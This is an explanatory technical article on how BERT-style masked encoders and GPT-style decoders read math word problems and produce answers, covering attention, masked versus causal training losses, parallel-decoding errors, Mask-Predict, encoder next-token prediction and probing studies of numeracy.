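# BERT-style masked encoders and numerical reasoning: reading word problems and writing solutions

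## How masked encoders and left-to-right decoders process a word problem

A math word problem is a short story containing quantities, with a question that takes some calculation to answer. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, divide it into a body, which describes a state of the world, and a question about an unknown quantity. Two families of language model process such text differently. BERT, which Google published in 2018, learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. OpenAI's GPT models learn by predicting the next word from the words before it, and most current large language models follow their design.

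Textbooks tend to assign masked encoders and left-to-right decoders different tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models like BERT as suited to understanding language and models like GPT as suited to generating it. Word problems don't fit this division well, since a solver has to understand a text and then produce something the text does not state.

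### Tokens, vectors and attention

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The model assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of BERT), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Without the position, BERT could not distinguish "26 salty and 17 sweet" from "17 salty and 26 sweet", because both contain the same tokens.

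The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a small network that processes every position separately. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced this architecture, the Transformer, and define attention as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

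Each token has a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V. Multiplying one token's query with another token's key gives a score of how well they match. Dividing by the square root of the key length, d_k, keeps the scores from growing too large, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The output for a token is the weighted sum of the values. If the weights for "sweet" are 0.7 on "17" and 0.3 on itself, its output is 0.7 times the value of "17" plus 0.3 times its own value. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, so one can capture grammar while another links a number to its noun. After a few layers, a token's vector represents the token in the context of this particular text.

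### Encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders

An encoder is a Transformer with bidirectional attention, which means every token can attend to every other token. It outputs one vector per token and does not generate text. To get answers from BERT, developers add an answer head, a small network that converts the vectors into one kind of answer, such as a span of the text.

A decoder, such as GPT, is a Transformer with causal attention, meaning that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The model sets the attention scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the vector at the last position, adds one token to the text, and repeats.

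An encoder-decoder combines the two, as the original Transformer did for translation. The encoder processes the input with bidirectional attention, and the decoder writes the output from left to right. An additional attention step takes queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder, so every output position has access to the whole input. Word-problem solvers often take this form. BERTGen, for example, uses BERT as the encoder and a Transformer decoder to write an equation. *MWPToolkit* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares BERTGen with GPT-2-based solvers and others.

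Masked encoders and left-to-right decoders are more similar in architecture than their names suggest. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) made the smaller BERT model the same size as the first GPT, and *BERT* describes the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention mask. The other large difference is the training objective.

### The two training losses

Causal language modelling trains a model to predict each token from the tokens before it. For a text of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a model with parameters θ, the loss is

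$$L_{\text{causal}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

At each position, the loss adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A token given a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts θ to reduce the total.

Bidirectional attention would make this task trivial. In a network with several layers, Devlin and colleagues point out, each word could indirectly "see itself": information about "26" flows to its neighbours in one layer and back again in the next, so the model could copy the target instead of predicting it. Masked language modelling avoids the problem by hiding some tokens and scoring the model on those alone. With M as the set of selected positions and $\tilde{x}$ as the altered text,

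$$L_{\text{masked}}=-\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid \tilde{x})$$

BERT's original training procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The paper gives the example "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" selected. The model receives the mask symbol, a random word such as "apple", or "hairy" itself in that position, and has to predict "hairy" in all three cases.

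BERT replaces some of the selected tokens with random ones and leaves others unchanged because the mask symbol never appears when the model is used. The model cannot tell which visible tokens are genuine, so it has to form a useful vector for each one. The effect is modest. When Devlin and colleagues masked all selected tokens instead, accuracy on a test of inference between sentences was 84.3%, compared with 84.2% for the original mix. The score for recognising names, using BERT's vectors without further training, fell from 94.9 to 94.0. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage follows another, and its total loss adds the loss from that task to the loss from the masked one.

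Suppose a training text says that Paco had 26 salty cookies, ate 9 and had 17 left. In causal training, the model predicts the 17 after seeing the other two numbers, so it faces the same subtraction as someone solving the problem. It also has to predict the 9, before anything in the text determines that number. Masked training may hide the 17, or it may hide the 9 and show the 17, in which case the missing number follows from 26 − 17. Masked training can therefore present the same relation with different numbers hidden. However, the model predicts fewer tokens on each pass, and masked training does not by itself define an order in which to write a solution.

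### The cookie problem in both designs

Lan and colleagues give this example. Paco has 26 salty cookies and 17 sweet ones. He eats 14 sweet cookies and 9 salty ones. How many salty cookies does he have left? The answer is 26 − 9 = 17, which happens to be the number of sweet cookies he started with, so a model that copied that number from the story would still be marked correct.

An encoder processes the story and the question together. In the first layer, the token "sweet" after "17" can attend to the word "salty" in the question, so the vector for "17 sweet" can reflect that the question is about the other kind of cookie. If the question were about sweet cookies instead, the equation would be 17 − 14 = 3, and the encoder's vectors for the story could change accordingly. The attention pattern makes this possible, but whether the vectors change in a useful way depends on training.

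In a decoder, the vector for "17 sweet" depends only on the words up to that point, so it is identical whichever question follows. Even within a phrase, English puts the number first, so the vector at "26" does not depend on "salty", and the link between the two can only appear at "salty" or later. But every position in the question can attend to the entire story. At the final question mark, the decoder can use all four quantities and the question that determines which two matter.

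Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced this late assembly in Llama-3.3-70B, a decoder with 80 layers. Using problems that the model answered correctly, they trained probes on each layer's vector at the position just before the answer. Probes are small models that test what information a vector contains. They could recover names and objects from the story only up to layer 22. The problem's numbers became recoverable at layer 40, where probe accuracy rose from chance to 0.77. Accuracy for the final answer rose to 0.93 at the last layer. The decoder therefore carried out work that depended on the question at the end of the text, over many layers.

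How much the left-to-right restriction lowers accuracy depends on the order of the text. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 decoders multiple-choice reading tests in two orders. Average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first, followed by the question and the answer options, and 54.54% with the passage last, a gap of 14.72 points. The gap was 2.30 points in encoder-decoders and 0.02 points in encoders such as BERT. A model that guesses would also show no gap, so the last figure is evidence about sensitivity to order, not skill. When the passage comes last, a decoder computes the vectors for the options before the passage appears, and later tokens cannot revise them. To check this explanation, Ok and Lee returned to the passage-first order and blocked the options from attending to the passage, which reduced accuracy to 42.46%.

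Word problems usually put the story before the question, which is the favourable order. The passage also came first in the tests where the decoders scored 69%, so there too the model computed the passage vectors before the question appeared. I would therefore be wary of assuming that the 14.72 points carry over to arithmetic.

 That figure measures a different arrangement of the text.

The mask still puts decoders at some disadvantage, and a simple way around it is to give the decoder the problem twice. As *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) explains, every token in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first, including words that come later in the sentence. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven commercial models from early 2025, using benchmarks that included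 two sets of mathematics problems. When the models had to answer without reasoning, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the extra length was not the cause. When the models reasoned step by step, the advantage mostly vanished, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because written reasoning often begins by restating the problem, and the restatement comes after the question.

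None of this shows that an encoder chooses the right numbers more often. Most comparisons of the two designs also change the training objective, as *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) notes about its own results. Devlin and colleagues changed both in an early test, when they trained a left-to-right model on BERT's data. It trailed the masked model by only half a point in judging the sentiment of a sentence (92.1% against 92.6%), but by ten points in marking the answer to a question in a passage (77.8 against 87.9). Adding a small bidirectional network on top raised the 77.8 to 84.9. Dukić (2025), in *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, comes closer to isolating the effect of attention. He removed the causal mask from layers of decoders that had already completed causal pretraining, and they became better at labelling individual words, though smaller models with less pretraining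 did not improve. Both results concern tasks that need a good vector at every word, whereas a word problem needs one answer at the end.

### Three abilities within "numerical reasoning"

Solving the cookie problem draws on three abilities, and a single score can hide which of them a model lacks.

Numeracy is knowledge of what numbers mean, such as their size, order and type. It includes knowing that 26 is more than 9, so Paco cannot run out of salty cookies. Choosing the quantities and operations means selecting 26 − 9 and ignoring the problem's other numbers, 17 and 14. Producing the result means calculating that 26 − 9 is 17.

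*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured the choice of operations and the calculation separately. For the cookie problem, one test would require the expression 26 − 9, another would require its value, and a third would replace the numbers with letters and require x − y. Without writing intermediate steps, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 decoders made more errors in calculating than in forming the expression on grade-school problems. They also often formed the wrong expression, and with letters in place of numbers, their accuracy at this was 45.7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 76.8% for a Qwen model with 32 billion.

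Irrelevant information interferes with the choice of operations. Qu and Gomes added a distracting clause to problems and traced the resulting failures to the layers where the model forms a plan of operations, before it fills in the numbers. Adjusting the strength of certain attention components in those layers fixed about half of the failures. The sweet cookies in Paco's problem are a similar distraction.

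Many solvers built on encoders never calculate. The software of Lan and colleagues replaces each number with a placeholder, so that 26, 17, 14 and 9 become n1, n2, n3 and n4, and the model predicts the template n1 − n4. An ordinary program puts the numbers back and does the subtraction. Answer accuracy is the share of problems for which the computed value is correct. A high score is evidence that the model predicts templates well, but it is weak evidence of numeracy, because the model would receive the same input if Paco had 2,600 cookies instead of 26.

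### The datasets

Seven datasets recur in the experiments on these abilities:

- **DROP**: Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, collected 96,000 questions about paragraphs that call for operations such as adding, counting or sorting.
- **AQuA-RAT**: *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) introduced this set of 100,000 algebra problems with answers and written explanations.
- **Math23K**: 23,162 problems in Chinese, each with a single equation.
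- **MAWPS**: an English collection of elementary problems, with 2,373 in the version that Patel and colleagues used.
- **SVAMP**: a test set of 1,000 simple English problems, which Patel and colleagues made by varying the questions and stories of existing ones.
- **GSM8K**: Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, wrote these 8,500 grade-school problems, which take two to eight steps.
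- **MATH-500**: 500 competition problems, which *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) uses as a harder test of quantitative reasoning.

Whether early access to the question can help depends on the dataset. Patel and colleagues trained solvers on complete problems, then tested them on MAWPS problems with the questions removed. The best solver still got 77.7% right, compared with 88.7% when the questions were present. A model without word-order information got 77.9% on the full problems. An encoder gains little from access to the question when the story alone is enough to predict the equation. SVAMP includes pairs of problems with the same story but different questions, so a solver that doesn't use the question cannot get both right.

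## Why filling in blanks does not by itself produce an answer

BERT learns to predict hidden tokens, so one way to get an answer from it would be to put mask symbols after the question and read off the predictions. This can work when the answer is a single token, but longer answers raise a problem that more accurate predictions would not solve.

### Filling two digits at once

Suppose each digit is a separate token and a model gives 19 and 20 a probability of one half each, and every other answer a probability of zero. For the first blank, 1 and 2 then have a probability of one half each, as do 9 and 0 for the second. These probabilities are correct, but a program that fills both blanks at once, choosing each digit independently, produces 10, 19, 20 and 29 a quarter of the time each, so half of its outputs are numbers that the model had given a probability of zero.

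Filling the blanks one at a time prevents mismatched digits. The program chooses a first digit, say 1, writes it into the text and runs the model again. Given the 1, the model assigns 9 a probability of one. If the program had chosen 2, the model would have assigned 0 a probability of one. The output is therefore always 19 or 20, but it can still be wrong because the second run does not help determine which of the two is correct.

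A decoder always works this way. It follows the chain rule of probability, which for a question $q$ and an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid q,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Filling all the blanks in one pass uses a different product, in which no answer token depends on any other:

$$p_{\text{parallel}}(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid q)$$

*Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the second product as an approximation of the first. The chain rule holds for any token order, so a masked model could also fill in the second digit before the first.

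The problem remains even if the program always picks the most probable digit for each blank. Suppose the model gives 19 a probability of 0.4, and 20 and 30 a probability of 0.3 each. The most probable first digit is 1 and the most probable second digit is 0, so the program writes 10, which the model gave a probability of zero. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example with words, in which independent predictions make "Harry Wars" the most likely title although "Harry Potter" is the coherent one.

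*Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) divides the error of a parallel step into two parts. One is the inaccuracy of the individual predictions. The other, the joint dependence error, measures how far the true joint distribution $p$ is from the product of its parts:

$$\sum_{x_1,x_2}p(x_1,x_2)\log\frac{p(x_1,x_2)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)}$$

In the first example, 19 and 20 each have a true probability of 1/2, but multiplying the separate probabilities of their digits gives 1/4, so the sum is log 2, or one bit. This is the amount of information that one digit carries about the other. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that this part of the error remains even when every individual prediction is exact.

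Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, measured the effect in BERT. They hid two adjacent words in sentences from a dataset of image captions and related statements, and calculated the perplexity of the correct pair. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model equally uncertain, so lower is better. Multiplying BERT's two independent predictions gave a perplexity of 74.68 per token. They then hid one word of the pair at a time and collected BERT's predictions for it given every possible neighbour. The joint distribution they computed to come closest to agreeing with all these predictions had a perplexity of 21.59. For two words at random positions, which usually depend less on each other, the improvement was smaller, from 19.01 to 12.68.

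The fitted distribution came from BERT's own predictions, so those predictions contained information about which words go together. Filling both blanks at once discarded that information. But the calculation takes more than 28,000 runs of the model for a single pair, so it is useful for studying BERT but impractical for generating text.

### The number of blanks and the amount of visible text

A decoder ends its answer by predicting a special end token. A masked model needs the number of blanks to be set before it starts. If each blank holds one digit, a model given two blanks cannot write 125, however high a probability it assigns to that number. The number of blanks also narrows the range of possible answers, since a whole number that fills two blanks must lie between 10 and 99. A test that supplies the correct number of blanks is therefore easier than one that doesn't.

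The share of hidden text matters too. In a passage of 40 tokens, BERT's training selects about 6. A program that writes such a passage from nothing starts with 40 mask symbols, far more than BERT saw in training. Amador Díaz López (2026) found in *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* that frozen BERT recovers a smaller share of the hidden words as more of the text is hidden. A word problem hides less, because the story and the question stay visible. Two blank digits after a 40-token story are well within the range BERT trained on. But if the written solution is as long as the story, half the text is hidden at the start.

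### Sampling text from BERT

Soon after BERT's release, Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, proposed a way to write with it that required no further training. They interpreted BERT as a Markov random field, a model that scores whole sequences and turns the scores into probabilities. For a sequence $X$ of $T$ tokens,

$$p(X)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\phi_t(X)$$

where $\phi_t(X)$ is based on the score BERT gives to the token at position $t$ when that position is masked and the others are visible. Z is the sum of these products over all possible sequences. With 30,000 tokens to choose from and 40 positions, there are about $10^{179}$ sequences, so no one can compute Z.

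Wang and Cho used Gibbs sampling to generate text from BERT. Their program starts with a row of mask symbols, then repeatedly picks a random position, masks it and draws a new token from BERT's prediction. Each draw takes the current state of the rest of the sequence into account, so the method avoids the error of filling every blank at once. The length of the sequence stays fixed. They produced 1,000 sequences of 40 tokens from each of two BERT models and from the first GPT, drawing only from the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

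Human raters judged the fluency of 100 samples from each model on a four-point scale. The averages were 2.65 for the smaller BERT model, 2.37 for the larger one and 2.80 for GPT. The BERT models' samples were more varied, scoring about 10 on a measure of similarity between samples from the same model, compared with 40 for GPT. BERT could therefore produce fairly fluent sentences, but the raters did not judge whether a sentence was a correct response to anything, which a word problem requires.

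The theory behind the method contained an error. In a blog post, *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak*, Cho explained that he had treated each token as if it affected only the score at its own position. But every token is also part of the input when BERT scores the other positions, so changing one token changes all the factors in the product. BERT's prediction for a masked position is therefore not the conditional probability that the formula implies. Cho added that it may be impossible to derive BERT's predictions from any joint distribution.

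The correction does not make the samples less fluent, but it means the procedure is not guaranteed to sample from the distribution that Wang and Cho's formula defines. Torroba Hennigen and Kim cite later work by Yamakoshi and others showing that resampling positions at random still leads to one stable distribution, but it may be a different one.

### Predictions that fit no joint distribution

A set of predictions can fail to fit any joint distribution. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) gives an example with two positions and a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b. When the second token is visible, the model predicts with 99% probability that the first is the same. When the first is visible, the model gives a and b 50% each for the second. The 50% predictions imply that the tokens are independent,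 but the 99% predictions imply that they nearly always match, so no joint distribution fits both.

A decoder cannot contradict itself in this way. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain this by counting the probabilities that a model can set freely. A joint distribution over two digits covers 100 combinations, and because their probabilities must add up to one, only 99 are free. A left-to-right model sets 9 probabilities for the first digit and 9 for the second digit after each of ten possible first digits, which is also 99. A masked model that predicts either digit from the other sets 9 for each of ten visible digits, in both directions, or 180 in total. Nothing in the architecture makes these 180 probabilities fit a single joint distribution. The argument concerns only consistency, which an untrained decoder has as much as a trained one.

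Young and colleagues tested for such contradictions in RoBERTa, a better-trained model with BERT's architecture. They took groups of four phrases that could fill the same place in a text, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Eight conditional probabilities link these words, and in a consistent model any seven of them determine the eighth. They calculated each probability from the other seven and compared it with RoBERTa's actual prediction. Across 7,431 groups of phrases, the natural logarithms of the two values differed by 0.836 in the smaller version of RoBERTa and 0.792 in the larger one, so one value was typically more than twice the other. Young and colleagues call their choice of phrases somewhat unprincipled and expect other choices to change the figures. Torroba Hennigen and Kim also found signs of incompatible predictions in BERT, using a different method.

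These contradictions can change an answer. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter encoder-decoder, was also trained on masked text. When Young and colleagues masked the same multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in two different ways, UL2's answers disagreed 14% of the time on average. In the 19-or-20 example, an inconsistent model could give 19 a different probability depending on which digit a program fills in first.

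Goyal and colleagues corrected the sampling method. Their program uses BERT's prediction only to propose a new token. It then scores the whole sequence with and without the change, and accepts or rejects the proposal according to a rule that guarantees convergence to the intended distribution. To score a sequence, the program masks each position in turn and runs the model each time. One sweep over a sequence of $T$ tokens therefore takes on the order of $T^2$ runs, compared with $T$ for Wang and Cho's method.

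### Mask-Predict

*Mask-Predict* (Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues, 2019) changed the training as well as the writing procedure. In its translation system, an encoder processes the source sentence, and a second network with bidirectional attention fills in the translation, in place of the usual decoder.

During training, the number of masked words in the translation varies uniformly from one to all of them, so some training examples are fully masked. Masked diffusion language models also train at all masking rates. The model sets the number of blanks by predicting the translation's length from an extra token in the encoder. It can try several lengths in parallel and keep the translation with the highest average log-probability.

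The writing procedure takes a fixed number of passes, T. In the first pass, the model fills all N blanks at once. Before each later pass (t = 1, 2, ...), the program masks the $N(T-t)/T$ words that the model predicted with the lowest confidence, and the model predicts them again from the words that remain. In one example with twelve tokens and three passes, the first pass produced the ungrammatical phrase "French combat completed completed". The program then masked eight tokens, and the second pass changed the phrase to "French combat troops was completed". Finally, the program masked four tokens, and the third pass replaced "departure" with the more fitting "withdrawal".

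For the two-digit answer, the first pass might produce 10, which is impossible. The second pass changes it to 19 if the program masks the 0, or to 20 if it masks the 1, because the model now predicts the masked digit from the one that remains.

The translation results follow the same pattern. With a single pass from English to German, 16.72% of the words were repetitions, a typical sign of independent predictions. With four passes, this fell to 1.07%, and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 18.05 to 25.94. Ten passes gave 27.03, compared with 27.74 for a left-to-right model of the same size. Going from four passes to ten raised the score by 2.5 points for translations of forty or more tokens, but by only 0.6 points for those of fewer than ten.

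It is hard to predict from these translation results how well the method would work for arithmetic, partly because a wrong length does less harm in translation. The system's best guess of the length was right only 16.1% of the time for German, yet supplying the true length raised the score only from 26.56 to 27.27. A translation can still be good with an extra word, but removing a digit from 125 makes it a different number.

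Some of the masked system's success also depended on training it with translations written by a left-to-right model. When Ghazvininejad and colleagues trained it on the original human translations instead, its score after ten passes fell from 27.03 to 24.61, and its score after one pass fell from 18.05 to 10.64. They suggested that the left-to-right model may have removed noise from the data, but could not confirm this.

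### An encoder that predicts the next token

Most of the obstacles above come from masked training or from the way a program fills the blanks, though *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) attributes pretrained decoders' advantage in generating text to BERT's design. Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024) tested the attention pattern separately in *ENTP* ("encoder-only next token prediction"). Their model trains on the same task as a decoder and writes from left to right, but all tokens written so far can attend to each other.

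The encoder processes the existing text and predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. After the program adds that token, the encoder processes the whole text again, so the vector for "17 sweet" can change once the question appears and again with every word of the answer. Because the model only predicts the next token, there is no mask symbol, no fixed number of blanks and no risk of incompatible predictions.

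Writing one token at a time takes much more computation with an encoder than with a decoder. A decoder's earlier vectors never change, so the program can store their keys and values and reuse them. For a text of $n$ tokens, each new token takes time proportional to $n$, and the whole text takes time proportional to $n^2$. An encoder has to recompute everything for each new token, which takes time proportional to $n^2$ per token and $n^3$ for the text. To write 200 tokens from nothing, one attention component in a decoder computes about 20,000 scores, while one in an encoder computes about 2.7 million. Mask-Predict also recomputes everything in each pass, but it needs only a few passes. With four passes, it was more than three times as fast as the left-to-right model but scored about two BLEU points lower.

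Recomputation also lets an encoder do things that a decoder of the same size cannot. Ewer and colleagues designed a task called Count3 to show this. Given a sequence of $n$ whole numbers, the model has to count the ordered pairs of positions whose two numbers, added to the last number in the sequence, give a multiple of $n$. The remainder of this count after division by $n$ becomes the next number in the sequence. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 2, the length is 4 and the last number is 2. The 1 paired with itself gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the 3 paired with itself gives 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. No other pair works, so the count is 2 and the next number is 2.

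Both the length and the last number change at every step, so a decoder gains little from what it stored earlier. Ewer and colleagues prove that a constant number of layers is enough for an encoder, while a decoder of fixed width would need layers in proportion to the sequence's length if a plausible but unproven conjecture holds about the time or memory that any algorithm for Count3 needs.

In the Count3 experiments, each sequence began with 16 random numbers, and the models had to extend it to 64. A small encoder reached almost perfect accuracy, and so did BERT after training on the task. Small decoders failed completely. A decoder with bidirectional attention over the first 16 numbers did slightly better but also failed. Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o struggled even after training on the task with the Count3 code in the prompt. Llama-3 did learn a simpler version that counts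 single numbers instead of pairs, so the prompt format was not the cause.

The limitation applies to decoders that have to give each number immediately. Ewer and colleagues show that a decoder could solve Count3 if it first wrote intermediate tokens in proportion to the sequence's length. They also constructed a related task with a fixed divisor, which lets a decoder reuse earlier work, and both the encoder and the decoder solved more than 99% of the sequences. For networks with two or more layers, they prove that encoders and decoders can each exactly represent some functions that the other cannot.

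Count3 is an artificial task, and few word problems resemble it. On ordinary web text, the encoder was slightly better at predicting the next token, with a perplexity of 104.6 against 110.5 for a decoder. Both models were small and scored poorly by the standards of large models, but the result is evidence that bidirectional attention does not prevent a model from writing. Bidirectional attention makes writing from left to right take more computation, and the other obstacles come from masked training and from filling several blanks at once.

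### The order of digits in addition

Writing from left to right also has a weakness in arithmetic, because carries move from right to left. Adding 58 and 67 by hand starts with 8 + 7 = 15, which gives a last digit of 5 and a carry of 1. Then 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so the answer is 125. A left-to-right decoder has to write the leading 1 first, even though it is carried from the columns to its right. Changing the last digit of the question by one can change every digit of the answer and its length. For example, 58 + 41 is 99, but 58 + 42 is 100.

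Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, tested how much the order of the digits matters. They trained a decoder with 10.6 million parameters from random weights to add numbers of up to three digits. One version learned to write answers normally and another to write them backwards, so that 125 became 521. With normal answers, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, it rose sharply at around 2,500 examples and came close to 100%. In one comparison, the final figures were 87.18% and 99.97%.

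Lee and colleagues explain the difference by how much information is needed to produce each digit. An algorithm that writes the leading digit first needs all the digits of both numbers, while one that starts on the right needs only two digits and a carry at each step. The decoder in the first version had access to all the digits, so the task was possible, but it had to learn a more complicated function.

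When the leading digit comes first, it also helps the model predict the next digit during training. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) illustrates this with the sum of two random single digits. If the tens digit is 1, the units digit is more likely to be small. Of the 45 pairs of digits that add up to 10 or more, nine have a sum ending in 0, one has a sum ending in 8, and none has a sum ending in 9. A model can use such patterns to improve its predictions without learning to add, but they help less when it has to produce the leading digit itself.

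Reversing the digits is not a general solution. Lee and colleagues found that it could lower accuracy in models pretrained on the normal format, and that their small models did poorly on numbers longer than those in training. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) adds that the improvement does not mean a model has learned the school method. Small Transformers that learned to add four numbers did not master the digits from right to left, even when the output was reversed.

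Ewer and colleagues also used reversed sums to compare encoders and decoders. With next-token training, the encoder needed fewer examples than the decoder. It also generalised better from adding numbers of up to 10 digits to adding numbers of up to 15. A masked model could fill in the units digit first without reversing the text, if it already has the right number of blanks and the procedure for choosing the next blank picks the units digit.

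## What BERT knows about numbers before any extra training

BERT's pretraining contains no task about quantity. If the hidden token is 17, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to 17, so putting the remaining probability on 18 gives the same loss as putting it on "sweet". BERT can learn about the size of numbers only from the contexts in which they appear. Researchers have tested what it learns by training probes on its vectors and by having it fill in missing numbers. Most of these tests date from 2019 to 2021 and used models that are small by current standards.

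### Reading a number's value from its vector

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, gave BERT numbers without surrounding sentences and trained three probes on the resulting vectors, keeping BERT's weights fixed. One probe had to pick the largest of five numbers of similar size. Another had to recover a number's value, such as 71.0 from the vector for "71", and the third had to add two numbers. Each probe was trained on 80% of the whole numbers in a range and tested on the remaining 20%, so memorising individual numbers would not help.

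For comparison, they ran the same probes on GloVe, which has one fixed vector per word, and on ELMo, an earlier language model that builds its vectors from characters. They also tested random vectors and trained and untrained versions of a small character-level network.

| Source of the vectors | Largest of five, 0–99 | Largest of five, 0–9,999 | Error in value, 0–99 | Error in value, 0–9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
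| Random vectors | 16% | 21% | 29.9 | 2,883 |
| Character network, untrained | 97% | 84% | 2.6 | 44 |
| GloVe | 90% | 72% | 2.2 | 174 |
| ELMo | 98% | 76% | 2.4 | 62 |
| BERT | 95% | 52% | 3.2 | 432 |
| Character network, trained on the task | 97% | 88% | 2.5 | 12 |

BERT did well on numbers below 100. On the widest range, it still beat the 20% accuracy expected from guessing, but it was the weakest of the pretrained models. Its error on the addition probe also grew with the range, from 4.6 on the smallest to 455 on the largest, compared with 0.9 and 46 for ELMo. The errors are root mean square errors, which give large misses extra weight.

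Wallace and colleagues suspect that BERT's subword tokens are the cause. BERT's vocabulary contains some numbers whole and splits others into pieces, and the splits may not follow place value. Thawani, Pujara and Ilievski, in *Numeracy enhances the Literacy of Language Models*, give the example of 4500, which can become 4 and 500 or 45 and 00 depending on the tokenizer. Two numbers of similar size can therefore be split quite differently. A character network receives every digit in order, but its accuracy also depends on how the digits are aligned. If padding follows the number, the tens digit of 11 is in the same position as the hundreds digit of 110. Moving the padding to the left made character networks substantially more accurate.

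That result supports the explanation, but ELMo also differs from BERT in architecture and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tokens. BERT learned from sentences, so the lack of context may also have put it at a disadvantage. One remedy is to split every number into single digits, as some developers later did when training BERT on arithmetic.

The probes were much worse outside the range of their training numbers. After training on numbers from −500 to 500, the probe on BERT's vectors usually gave larger numbers a value near the top of that range. In the list task, a probe trained on numbers up to 150 picked the largest number 35% of the time when the numbers were between 151 and 160, and 11% of the time when they were between 151 and 180, which is worse than guessing. The character network trained on the task was right 81% and 75% of the time. A complete question-answering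 system built on GloVe and characters also did worse when Wallace and colleagues multiplied the numbers in DROP's paragraphs by 11 to 100. Its score on questions about the largest or smallest item fell from 67.7 to 32.0.

### What a successful probe leaves open

The untrained character network beat BERT by a wide margin on the larger ranges. Its weights were random, so the probe must have learned to compute the values from the digits, which the network passed on in a usable form. A probe can therefore succeed even if pretraining taught the model nothing about quantity. Random vectors are a weaker control than an untrained network because they remove the number's spelling as well as its meaning.

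The addition probe is also limited because it is a three-layer network trained on correct sums, so it can learn to add. If it outputs 35 for 26 and 9, the vectors for the two numbers contain enough information about their values, but the probe may have done all the adding.

Later work uses stricter checks. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), a study of decoders, confirmed that its probes scored zero on random vectors and on vectors shuffled among the numbers. These checks rule out probes that succeed without any numerical pattern in the vectors.

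Even when a model's vectors do contain information about numbers, the model may not use it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven decoders with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Simple linear probes on the models' vectors identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The difficulty came from mixing notations, since the models compared numbers in the same notation perfectly. Fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of their answers from 57% to 92%. These models are decoders, but an encoder could also fail to use information it contains.

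A failed probe is not conclusive either, because a simple probe can miss information that a more complex one finds. For numbers up to 999, the error on BERT's vectors was 64 with linear regression and 29 with a three-layer probe.

### Newer tests of encoders

BERT's vectors for small numbers in sentences have a clear order. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, collected vectors for the numbers 1 to 9 from sentences such as "I have a total of 3 apples." Numbers closer in value had more similar vectors, with a near-perfect fit across tasks that included counting, comparison and arithmetic. GPT-2 showed the same broad pattern, so there is little sign that masked training arranges the vectors for these nine numbers differently from next-word training.

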